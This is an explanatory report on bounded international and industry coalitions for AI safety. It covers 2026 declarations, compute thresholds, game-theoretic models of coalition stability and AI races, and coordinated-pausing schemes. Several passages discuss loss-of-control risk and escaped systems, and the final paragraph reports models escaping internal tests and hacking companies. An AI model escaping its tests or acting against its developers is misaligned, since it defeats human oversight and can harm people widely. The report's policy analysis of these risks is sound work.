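# Bounded international coalitions for AI safety and how their scope changes

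## What is a bounded coalition for AI safety, and what does it limit?

No single agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) binds every country that builds or uses it. Governments and companies have instead made agreements in limited groups, and two agreements from 2026 show how different these groups can be. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a statement about protecting the technology and infrastructure on which AI depends. *Secure Foundations* (Tulsa Today, 2026), a reprint of the State Department's release, names the partners as the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Four months earlier, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China had proposed in 2025. *29 countries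 sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds Brazil, Serbia and ten African states.

The ten San Francisco signatories call themselves "aligned partners", and all take part in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. They want to keep hostile actors from stealing or acquiring sensitive technology, and to protect the ports, energy systems and communications networks that serve the AI industry. Their text contains very little about the risk of an AI system helping someone to make a pathogen. WAICO is open to all states. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, writes in a newspaper column, *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual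 majority"), that its founding agreement gives each member one vote in the council and limits the organisation to civilian uses of AI, which would exclude AI in weapons.

Both groups are bounded coalitions. A bounded coalition is a voluntary group that limits its membership, the AI systems it covers, or the uses and risks it covers. Those three limits make up its scope.

### The three limits

The membership limit sets who can belong to the coalition. Some coalitions admit only states that share an alliance or an outlook, some admit only companies, and some mix the two. A state or developer that has not joined is an outsider, and a coalition's accession rule is its test and procedure for admitting new members. That rule can be very simple. When France gathered governments and companies in Paris on 9 November 2026 to sign a declaration on AI safety, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration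 on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) included a note that the statement "remains open to new endorsements".

The capability limit decides which AI systems a coalition covers. The Paris declaration, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), covers only "frontier models", the most capable AI models of the day. The San Francisco Declaration has no capability limit. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, although researchers usually keep that phrase for machines far beyond human ability. President Trump ordered the change from "artificial intelligence", as Daily Excelsior reported in *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains*, and a footnote to the declaration defines the new term as "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

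The domain limit is the list of risks, uses or sectors that a coalition covers. In the fuller copy of the Paris text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also include risks from a model acting with growing independence or against its makers' intentions, up to loss of human control. WAICO excludes military AI from its domain and covers nearly everything else.

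A coalition need not set all three limits. WAICO excludes no state, and Sytnik mentions no capability limit, but it is still bounded by its domain and because most states have not joined.

### Frontier models, training compute and evaluations

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The definition is relative, so an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model when developers build better ones. A coalition that wants a more stable threshold can measure two things.

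One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's computers perform while training the model. For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A coalition with its line at 10²⁵ would leave this model out, and a coalition with its line at 10²⁴ would cover it. The attraction of the measure is that a developer can work it out before training starts. Its weakness is that it counts effort and only hints at ability. Models can also improve after release, when other people train them further on data of their own, as Kerry,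 Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy*.

The other possible measure is what the model can do, which requires an evaluation, or a test of the model's abilities or behaviour. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for instance, testers might tell it to break into a machine on an isolated network and count how often it succeeds. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get the model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Results depend heavily on how the testers set up the task and how hard they try, so two laboratories can test the same model and disagree. The Paris signatories therefore agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results.

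### Developers, states and overseers

These coalitions include developers, states and overseers, and each contributes something different. Developers are the companies that build the models, and only they can immediately delay a release or shut a system down. States can pass laws, license exports and punish violations. Overseers are mainly the evaluation institutes that several governments have set up, along with independent testers. They examine and measure what developers build, but usually have no power to forbid anything.

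A company can join a coalition without its government joining. The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but the US government appears on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list of signatories. When a state signs, companies' obligations change only once the state writes its commitment into a law, a licence or a contract.

The table lists the main arrangements, including three not yet discussed. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the evaluators' network below, links government evaluators. The third is a declaration on AI policy that governments signed under Pax Silica in June 2026. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, so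 it concerns AI safety mainly because its members agreed to keep safety rules light.

| Arrangement | Year | Kind of party | Members | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Developers | 4 at founding | Safety practices for frontier models |
| Evaluators' network | 2024 | Overseers | 10 at founding | Methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
| Pax Silica AI declaration | June 2026 | States | Nearly three dozen | Pro-growth AI policy |
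| WAICO | July 2026 | States | 38 founders by August | Civilian AI, including safety, standards and access |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | States and developers | 9 governments and 9 companies on the Dutch list | Frontier models: misuse, loss of control, incident reporting |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | States | 10 | Sensitive technology and critical infrastructure in AI supply chains |

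### Joining freely and being bound

A "voluntary" agreement can be one that parties choose whether to join, or one that they choose whether to follow after joining. Every coalition in the table is voluntary in the first sense, but not necessarily in the second. Kerry and colleagues list the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as binding, meaning that a state that chooses to join takes on legal obligations.

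WAICO rests on an agreement of this legal kind, though signing it was only the first step. In November 2026, China became the first founder to approve the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Even a party that has completed every step faces only mild pressure to comply, because members settle disputes by consultation and Sytnik finds no compulsory arbitration in the text.

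The two November texts are looser. The San Francisco signatories "affirm" and "declare" a shared understanding of what needs protection, and resolve to set up working groups; five are proposed. The Paris signatories "commit", but the Dutch government filed the document as a diplomatic statement, and the text sets no penalty for breaking a promise. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

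### Depth and breadth

An agreement's depth is how much it makes its members do that they would not have done anyway. A long list of duties can therefore be shallow. The developers in Paris undertook to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can keep that promise without changing what it does. The developers also undertook to build in ways of shutting a model down, during training and internal use as well as after release. This requires more change, at least from a developer that has no such mechanism.

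Breadth is how many of the relevant parties an agreement includes, so who the members are matters more than how many there are. Kerry and colleagues write that, up to the end of 2024, only a small number of countries and large companies had the money and data to build the most advanced models. By Sytnik's account, WAICO had 38 founders by 12 August, none of them from the G7 or the European Union. That membership might be broad enough for a rule about rice-farming software, but for a rule about frontier models it leaves out the United States, home to several of the leading developers. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel through which each government would notify the other of serious AI incidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet working. It would have only two members, but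 for some purposes those are the relevant parties. Kerry and colleagues hold that no wider consensus on limits to military AI is possible until Washington and Beijing agree.

The same authors expect a trade-off between depth and breadth, in which like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply and wider groups have to work from narrower common ground. This is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't always hold. Alignment may make deep cooperation possible, but the partners also have to want it. The San Francisco Declaration, for example, contains hardly any operative duties, even though the ten partners that produced it described themselves as aligned.

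### A norm for everyone and an institution for everyone

A universal safety norm is a rule on AI safety that every state and developer is expected to follow, whether or not they all belong to one institution. For example, testing frontier models for dangerous abilities before release could become such a norm. Several organisations might oversee it, or none might.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the political scientist John Ruggie's definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states by "generalized" principles, which set out proper conduct for a whole class of actions. Under this definition, the principles must be general, but the group can be fairly small. Natorski also draws on work that defines multilateralism as an inclusive, routine and non-discriminatory practice, which distinguishes it from "minilateralism"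 (cooperation in small groups) and from coalitions of the willing. A bounded coalition may therefore meet Ruggie's definition but not the second one.

Norms can also develop before institutions do. Maas and Villalobos (2023) observe in their review, *International AI Institutions*, that when talks on a formal regulator stall, a forum such as the G7 can set informal standards of behaviour. These are harder to enforce than law, but they can still have influence and gain adherents. It is just as possible for an institution to grow without establishing norms. For example, every state could join WAICO next year, and there might still be no rule anywhere on testing a model before release.

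### Four ways in which scope moves

A coalition can gain or lose members, raise or lower its capability line, add or drop domains, and strengthen or weaken its duties. The first three changes alter the coalition's limits. The fourth alters its depth, but it belongs on the list because negotiators can trade depth against the limits, for example by weakening a duty to gain another signatory.

Changes in membership are the easiest to see. WAICO went from 29 founders to 38 in under a month. The Paris Call's list of signatories changed within a day. The Canadian copy of 9 November lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch copy of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the governments to nine, and omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. It lists no civil-society signatories. The San Francisco group may grow too. *US, 9 partners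 sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (A News, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days.

Capability thresholds are easier to misread, because raising one narrows the coalition's scope. A coalition that raises its threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations covers fewer models. If the threshold stays fixed, the coalition covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper.

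Pax Silica's domain has changed. It started in December 2025 as an initiative on supply chains for silicon and critical minerals, and six months later governments were using it to agree on how lightly to regulate AI. Duties tend to change in smaller steps, sometimes by a word. The Canadian copy of the Paris Call has a sentence on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy adds verification to that list, meaning checks on whether parties do what they promised. The addition creates no duty by itself, but a signatory could cite it in later talks.

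Kerry and colleagues describe coalitions as working outward from a central core in concentric circles. This description fits membership well but doesn't show how the other three limits change. A coalition can double its members in the same year that it drops a domain and weakens a duty.

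## Why start with a few parties instead of everyone?

Ten governments can settle a text faster than 190, although a smaller agreement leaves outsiders who could undo its work. Economists and political scientists give another reason to start small. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so an agreement lasts only if its members are better off inside it than outside. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that meet this condition. For many problems, a small group can meet it when a group of all states can't.

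### The smallest group that gains

Imagine ten equal states, each deciding whether to restrain its AI development. Restraint costs a state 4, in lost growth or military advantage. It also makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including the one that held back. If z states restrain themselves, the payoffs are

restrained state: z − 4

unrestrained state: z

A state that holds back loses 4 and gains only 1 from its own restraint, so it is better off by 3 if it carries on developing, whatever the others do. If all ten states follow this reasoning, each gets 0, although each would get 6 if they all held back. This is a ten-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated.

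Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, asked how many players must cooperate for the cooperators to be better off than if nobody cooperated, even if no one else joins them. He called this number k. Among the ten states k is 5, because four restrained states only break even and five gain 1 each. The other five states are free riders, which gain 5 each from the coalition's restraint without restraining themselves. Schelling expected members to be "resentful of the free riders", but the members are still better off than they would be with no coalition. Five willing states therefore have a reason to start without waiting for the rest.

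### Why a voluntary group stops growing

Whether the five stay together depends on what the others would do if one left. Suppose they agree that the arrangement ends if membership falls below five. A state that left would then reduce its own payoff from 1 to 0, so none gains by leaving. A sixth member would gain by leaving, because the other five would still benefit from restraint and would carry on without it. It would get 5 outside the group, compared with 2 inside. For the same reason, no outsider would have joined the five in the first place.

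Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that the stable group in this kind of game is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit. Here the ratio is 4, so the stable group has five states. With these numbers, if one state left, the other four would break even by continuing, so they would have no strong reason to stop. At a cost of 4.5, the stable group is still five, but the remaining four would lose 0.5 each by continuing, which makes their threat to stop believable.

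States deal with each other repeatedly, and game theorists have shown that patient players in that position can sustain cooperation in a group of any size by threatening to punish whoever cheats. Barrett adds that the punishers must still want to punish when the time comes, and this requirement leads to the same limit of five. Suppose all ten states restrain themselves and one cheats for a year. Under the strategy he examines, the cheat then makes amends by restraining itself for a year while the other nine drop their restraint. Each of the nine gets 1 during that year, but would get 6 by forgiving the cheat and resuming the agreement. They would therefore forgive it, and the cheat knows this beforehand. In a group of five, punishing and forgiving are both worth 1, so the threat just holds.

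Barrett called his predictions "powerful if depressing", because a group can include everyone only when its members have little to gain from cooperating. Changing only how much the ten states give up through restraint shows why.

| Cost of restraint | Stable group | Gain to each member | Total gain, all ten states | Total gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 17 | 85 |
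| 4 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

In a group of ten states, two can gain from restraint on their own if each gives up little, and the other eight stay out. If each state must give up almost as much as it would gain from restraint by all ten, then all ten have to take part before any of them gains, and the gain is tiny.

The model treats all states as identical, though Barrett concedes they are not. This matters a lot for frontier AI because a few states host most of the leading developers. Two or three of those states could reach k, while 50 states without such developers might not.

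### Making outsiders pay

Each outsider gains 3 by staying out, so a penalty above 3 makes joining the better choice. With a penalty of 3.5 and five members, an outsider gets 1.5 and would get 2 by joining. With nine members, the last outsider gets 5.5 and would get 6 by joining. All ten therefore join, and the coalition never has to impose the penalty. The coalition could achieve the same result by offering a club benefit, an advantage that members share and can deny to outsiders. Access to advanced chips would work if it was worth more than 3 to each outsider. The economist William Nordhaus argued for a climate club of this kind, with tariffs on countries that stay out, and Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from free riding on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

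The penalty has to be one that members would be willing to impose. If the five outsiders hold out, each member can lose no more than 1 by penalising them before it is worse off than it would be with no coalition. The five members can therefore lose 5 in total, and they must inflict losses of more than 15. Cutting off a product that only members can make might achieve this ratio, but a tariff that hurts both sides equally would not. Outsiders can also respond to a chip embargo by building their own chips, and once they succeed, the coalition loses its leverage over them.

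Expelling a member that breaks the rules raises a similar difficulty. If the other members would rather not shrink the group, expulsion hurts them too, which makes the threat doubtful. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) describes this problem but shows that expulsion can still sustain cooperation. Among the ten states, a coalition of eight can expel a cheat and still gain from restraint, but a coalition of five cannot, because five is the smallest that gains from restraint.

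### When one outsider is enough

The risk so far has been additive, meaning that each restrained state removes the same amount of danger whatever the others do. In a weakest-link risk, everyone's safety depends on the least careful party, as the safety of an island depends on the lowest part of its sea wall. Suppose restraint still lowers a state's payoff by 4, but a single unrestrained state is certain to cause a disaster, and avoiding the disaster is worth 10 to each state. Five restrained states would then each lose 4 and gain nothing, and so would nine.

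The temptation to free ride also disappears. If nine states hold back, the tenth gets 6 by joining them and 0 by refusing. This is Schelling's case in which k equals the whole population and "the only worthwhile coalition" is everyone. Ten states that trusted each other would keep such an agreement without any penalty, but they would need a lot of trust. Suppose a state thinks each of the other nine is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all nine do so is only 39%, so the state would gain 3.9 on average from its own restraint and give up 4.

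A small coalition is still useful against a weakest-link risk if it can constrain outsiders. A coalition that restrains only its own members limits them without reducing the risk. If five states controlled the supply of chips and could stop everyone else from building the dangerous system, each would get 6, less the cost of policing. Controlling the supply of computing power is the most likely way to constrain outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

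Outsiders can also cancel the benefits of restraint without causing a disaster. In Schelling's whaling example, if enough ships hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back gain nothing by it, however many they are. He contrasts this with whalers who want a lighthouse and need only enough contributors to share the cost. AI restraint would resemble the whaling example if engineers, investors and customers left restrained developers for unrestrained ones, which then grew faster than before. A coalition that paid for research on safety methods anyone could use would be closer to the lighthouse.

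The weakest-link example makes the extreme assumption that any unrestrained state is certain to cause the disaster, and relaxing it changes the result. If each unrestrained state independently has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the total risk from ten such states is 9.6%, and it falls to 4.9% if five hold back. Restraint by half the states then removes about half the danger, as it would if the risk were additive. If each state's chance is 50%, the same restraint lowers the total only from 99.9% to 96.9%. Classifying an AI risk therefore requires estimating how likely a single careless developer is to cause the whole harm.

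Scholefield and colleagues list the main risks that treaty proposals address, and few of them fit either type exactly. Biased or unreliable systems mostly harm the people who use them or are subject to their decisions, so a state can protect many of its own citizens by itself, and each added precaution brings some benefit. Fake content is similar, although it crosses borders more easily. Cyberattacks have features of both types, because every model with good safeguards removes one source of help for attackers, but a capable model without them can serve attackers anywhere. Biological weapons are closer to the weakest-link type, because one badly guarded model might be all that an attacker needs from AI. The attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, so controls on those can partly compensate for weak safeguards on a model.

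Loss of control is the hardest risk to classify. If one escaped system could do worldwide damage, loss of control is a weakest-link risk, and outsiders matter as much as members. If other systems and ordinary defences could contain an escaped system, each additional careful developer helps. Experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are, and therefore about how much a partial coalition is worth.

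### Depth against breadth

A state in the ten-state example can only hold back or carry on, but real negotiators also choose how much to ask of each member. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, uses a model by Barrett in which ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Without an agreement, each cuts 40 units and the ten together gain 38,000. Countries that sign an agreement choose the cut that is best for them as a group, so each new member raises the amount every member must cut. Each member cuts 80 units if two countries sign, 120 if three sign, and 400 if all ten sign.

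Only three countries join, because once three are in, a fourth would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The total gain rises to 57,200, out of a possible 200,000.

A shallower agreement that included everyone could achieve as much. On the FAO's figures, if all ten countries cut 62 units each, the total gain would again be about 57,200. A country that quit while the others kept their promises would profit by only about 60, compared with 16,200 if the agreement required the full 400 units from all ten. The profit from quitting grows with the square of the extra effort required. A modest penalty can therefore hold a large group to a modest duty, but a demanding duty needs either an enormous penalty or a small group. This is one source of the trade-off between depth and breadth. Among AI rules, a duty to report serious incidents could attract many governments because it requires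 little of them, far less than a duty to stop training a model.

Because of this trade-off, high compliance is weak evidence that a treaty is succeeding. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a 1996 paper, which Barrett quotes, that states mostly keep their treaties because they avoid treaties that would require deep cooperation. Barrett thinks this puts too much weight on enforcement. In his model, the coalition ends up small even if states always keep their word, because under international law they are expected to honour what they sign but are free not to sign.

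### Admitting members in sequence

A coalition might avoid some of this trade-off by growing in stages. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observe that many multilateral organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include. They argue that founders can have a rational reason to start small, and that admission standards and the order and speed of entry deserved more study.

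Starting with a few parties can produce a stricter rule when states differ in what they want. Suppose the ten states prefer rules of different strictness, from 10 for the keenest down to 1 for the most reluctant. If they all negotiate at once and each has a veto, the rule comes out at 1. If the three keenest start alone, even the least keen of them will accept a rule of 8. The next state would prefer 7, but it may accept 8 if membership brings it chips or customers. Each later applicant faces the same finished rule and cannot bargain it down before joining.

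The benefit of starting with a few parties depends on what newcomers can do after they join. If members reset the rule by majority vote after every admission, the rule moves towards the middle and ends between 5 and 6 when all ten have joined. An accession rule meant to keep standards high does little good if a simple majority can amend them later.

Growth can also make joining more or less attractive. In the ten-state example, the advantage of staying out is 3 whatever the coalition's size. Schelling also describes cases in which this advantage shrinks as members join, so that each new member needs a smaller inducement, and cases in which it grows. A common testing standard might become easier to spread as developers adopt it, because those outside would meet more customers who expected it. An agreement not to sell a dangerous product might become harder to expand, because the last seller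 outside it would have the whole market.

The main objection to growing in stages is that latecomers may reject rules they had no part in writing. The founders already wanted strict rules, while the most reluctant states join last and may include those whose behaviour matters most. If three keen states follow a rule with a strictness of 8, but the leading developers are in a state that would accept only 3, the rule has little effect on frontier AI. That is tolerable for an additive risk, because the founders' own restraint still does some good, but it defeats the purpose for a weakest-link risk. Founders who expect to need a particular state later therefore have a strong reason to consult it before they fix the text, even if the rules end up somewhat less strict.

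Latecomers who reject the founders' rules can also form their own coalition. If the other five of the ten states made their own agreement, also ending if anyone left, all ten would be restrained and each would get 6. A state that quit either group would end that group's agreement and get 5. Two rival coalitions could then restrain all ten states, which one voluntary coalition could not. Both would have to restrain the same activity, though, and each would need a way to see that the other was doing it.

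### When two rivals would both pause

The smallest possible coalition has two members. Many people assume that even this wouldn't work for the most advanced AI, because the United States and China would each rather race than stop, whatever the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model of two states developing superintelligence, as researchers use the term. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The economists Fudenberg and Koh have modelled restraint among AI developers rather than states.

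Each state either races or pauses. One eventually wins, and a winner that paused wins safely. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Racing against a paused rival improves a state's chance of winning. The higher σ is, the more uncertain the outcome is, and the less a lead or racing helps.

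Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins are catastrophes. Its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This falls below 0.5 once C passes about 1.6, and from that point a state prefers to pause if it expects its rival to pause. It takes a much higher C to make a state pause while its rival races, because pausing then gives up most of its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for equal rivals:

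| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Above the higher one, both pause without an agreement. In between, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. A two-member coalition would be most useful in this range, since it could help each side believe that the other will pause.

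A large lead creates a different problem. If one state is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time on equal terms, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses while the weaker state races. The leader has little reason to risk a catastrophe because it is likely to win anyway, whereas the weaker state has little chance unless it races. A coalition of the two would then need some payment or penalty to keep the weaker state in.

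The result depends heavily on what a pause means. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and it does so without risk. One of the two states always builds superintelligence in the end. A lasting prohibition, under which nobody wins, would have different payoffs and might be harder to sustain. The 15% figure is also uncertain. The paper bases it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control, and it acknowledges that such estimates are shaky.

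Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. They also write that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

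They also list simplifications that bear on the choice between a few parties and many. In their model, the race ends with the first superintelligence, so only the winner's carefulness matters. In reality, the loser might still build its own, and its carelessness could cause the catastrophe that the winner avoided. Based on an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, they expect that adding states would shrink the range of conditions in which a pause is rational.

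## Can AI developers restrain themselves together?

Developers can slow frontier AI development sooner than any government, because they decide when a training run starts and when a model goes on sale. But they compete for the same customers and engineers, so a company that holds back alone may lose both. Since 2023, leading developers have made several joint safety promises, each involving a different group of companies.

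### Who has joined whom

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, after making voluntary safety commitments to the White House. A reposted news article, *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*, describes it as a nonprofit for discussion and action on AI safety. The founders opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety. These criteria also limit membership by capability, since a company without a frontier model cannot apply. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

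A more varied group made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 companies came from Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East and included China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said they had also promised to "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Four more companies joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company decides for itself which risks are too great and whether it has reduced them enough, so two signatories could make opposite decisions about the same model without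 breaking the commitments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has a much narrower membership. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The list includes no Chinese companies, and it omits Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed at Seoul.

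The six agreed to four layers of control. Engineers monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor assesses both, and a board committee oversees all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor and no single testing method. The accord also creates no legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, bluntly summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

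None of the four layers sets a point at which a company must stop. The Accord requires fairly little change from a developer that already tests its models and lets outsiders examine them. The signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may matter more, because it gives rivals a place to discuss a stopping point.

### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed proposal for such a stopping point dates from September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe a scheme with five steps:

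1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and delays its release. The developer also halts work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and holds back related research papers.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with similar models of their own.
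4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In the third step, every developer pauses when one finds a danger, so a developer that tests properly and reports what it finds risks losing much less ground to its competitors. If only the company that found the danger had to stop, it could fall months behind, which would give it a reason not to test thoroughly.

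The scheme also creates new disputes. Each of the other developers has a motive to say that its model isn't "similar" to the one that failed, and Alaga and Schuett don't settle how to measure similarity or what counts as failing. They want the threshold for failing to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but too high a threshold would let a dangerous model through. Participants would also have to stop publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of frontier models, because a developer cannot restrict access to a model that others have already downloaded.

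Alaga and Schuett set out four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes developers comply. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, and each contract requires a pause if any client's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A whistleblower programme could expose companies that skip the tests, and an auditor entitled to read documents and interview staff could find out more.

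The idea had early support among specialists. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the question was about a laboratory's own models, and a company finds it far easier to accept a pause for its own failure than for a competitor's.

### The problem of competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for old ones, which is much the same harm that a cartel does. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as the obstacle their scheme most needs to overcome.

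A safety motive may not be a defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that a group of competitors could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, though a narrow technical safety standard would stand a better chance than a general slowdown.

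The legal risk differs between the four versions of coordinated pausing. A company that pauses on its own after reading about a rival's failed test has made no agreement, and one that pauses because a statute requires it is obeying the law. An agreement among developers carries the most risk, and a shared auditor only partly reduces it. The auditor could tell its clients that a model had failed without sharing commercial secrets, but a court might still ask whether the clients had used the auditor to agree to limit what they sold.

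Governments could remove the doubt with an exemption, but it would need to be narrow. It could protect the exchange of test results and a pause triggered by a published test, while leaving prices, customers and hiring under the ordinary rules. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government help for a slowdown could mainly protect the incumbents' profits. An exemption would do this if it let six large companies decide when everyone else may release a model.

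### Promises with conditions

A company can reduce the danger of restraining itself alone by making its promise conditional. The simplest condition is that every rival makes the same promise. If even one rival refuses, no company has to restrain itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from late 2026, describes an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

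A lower threshold would be more useful. A developer's promise could take effect once a few named rivals had made it too, even if others refused, just as five states were enough in the ten-state example.

Other promises depend on the company's position relative to its competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, used to require the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic loosened that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

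A developer has reason to promise to pause only when it is ahead, since a pause by a company in third place may do little except take that company out of the race. But if two developers are level and each has made this promise, neither has to pause, even though the pressure to cut corners is strongest when the race is close. The condition can also end a pause soon after it starts, because a leader that stops gives its rivals time to catch up.

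### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which did not commit their employers to anything. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarises the statement as a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. The Center for AI Safety covered it that summer in a newsletter titled *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, alongside reports that models had escaped internal tests and hacked companies.

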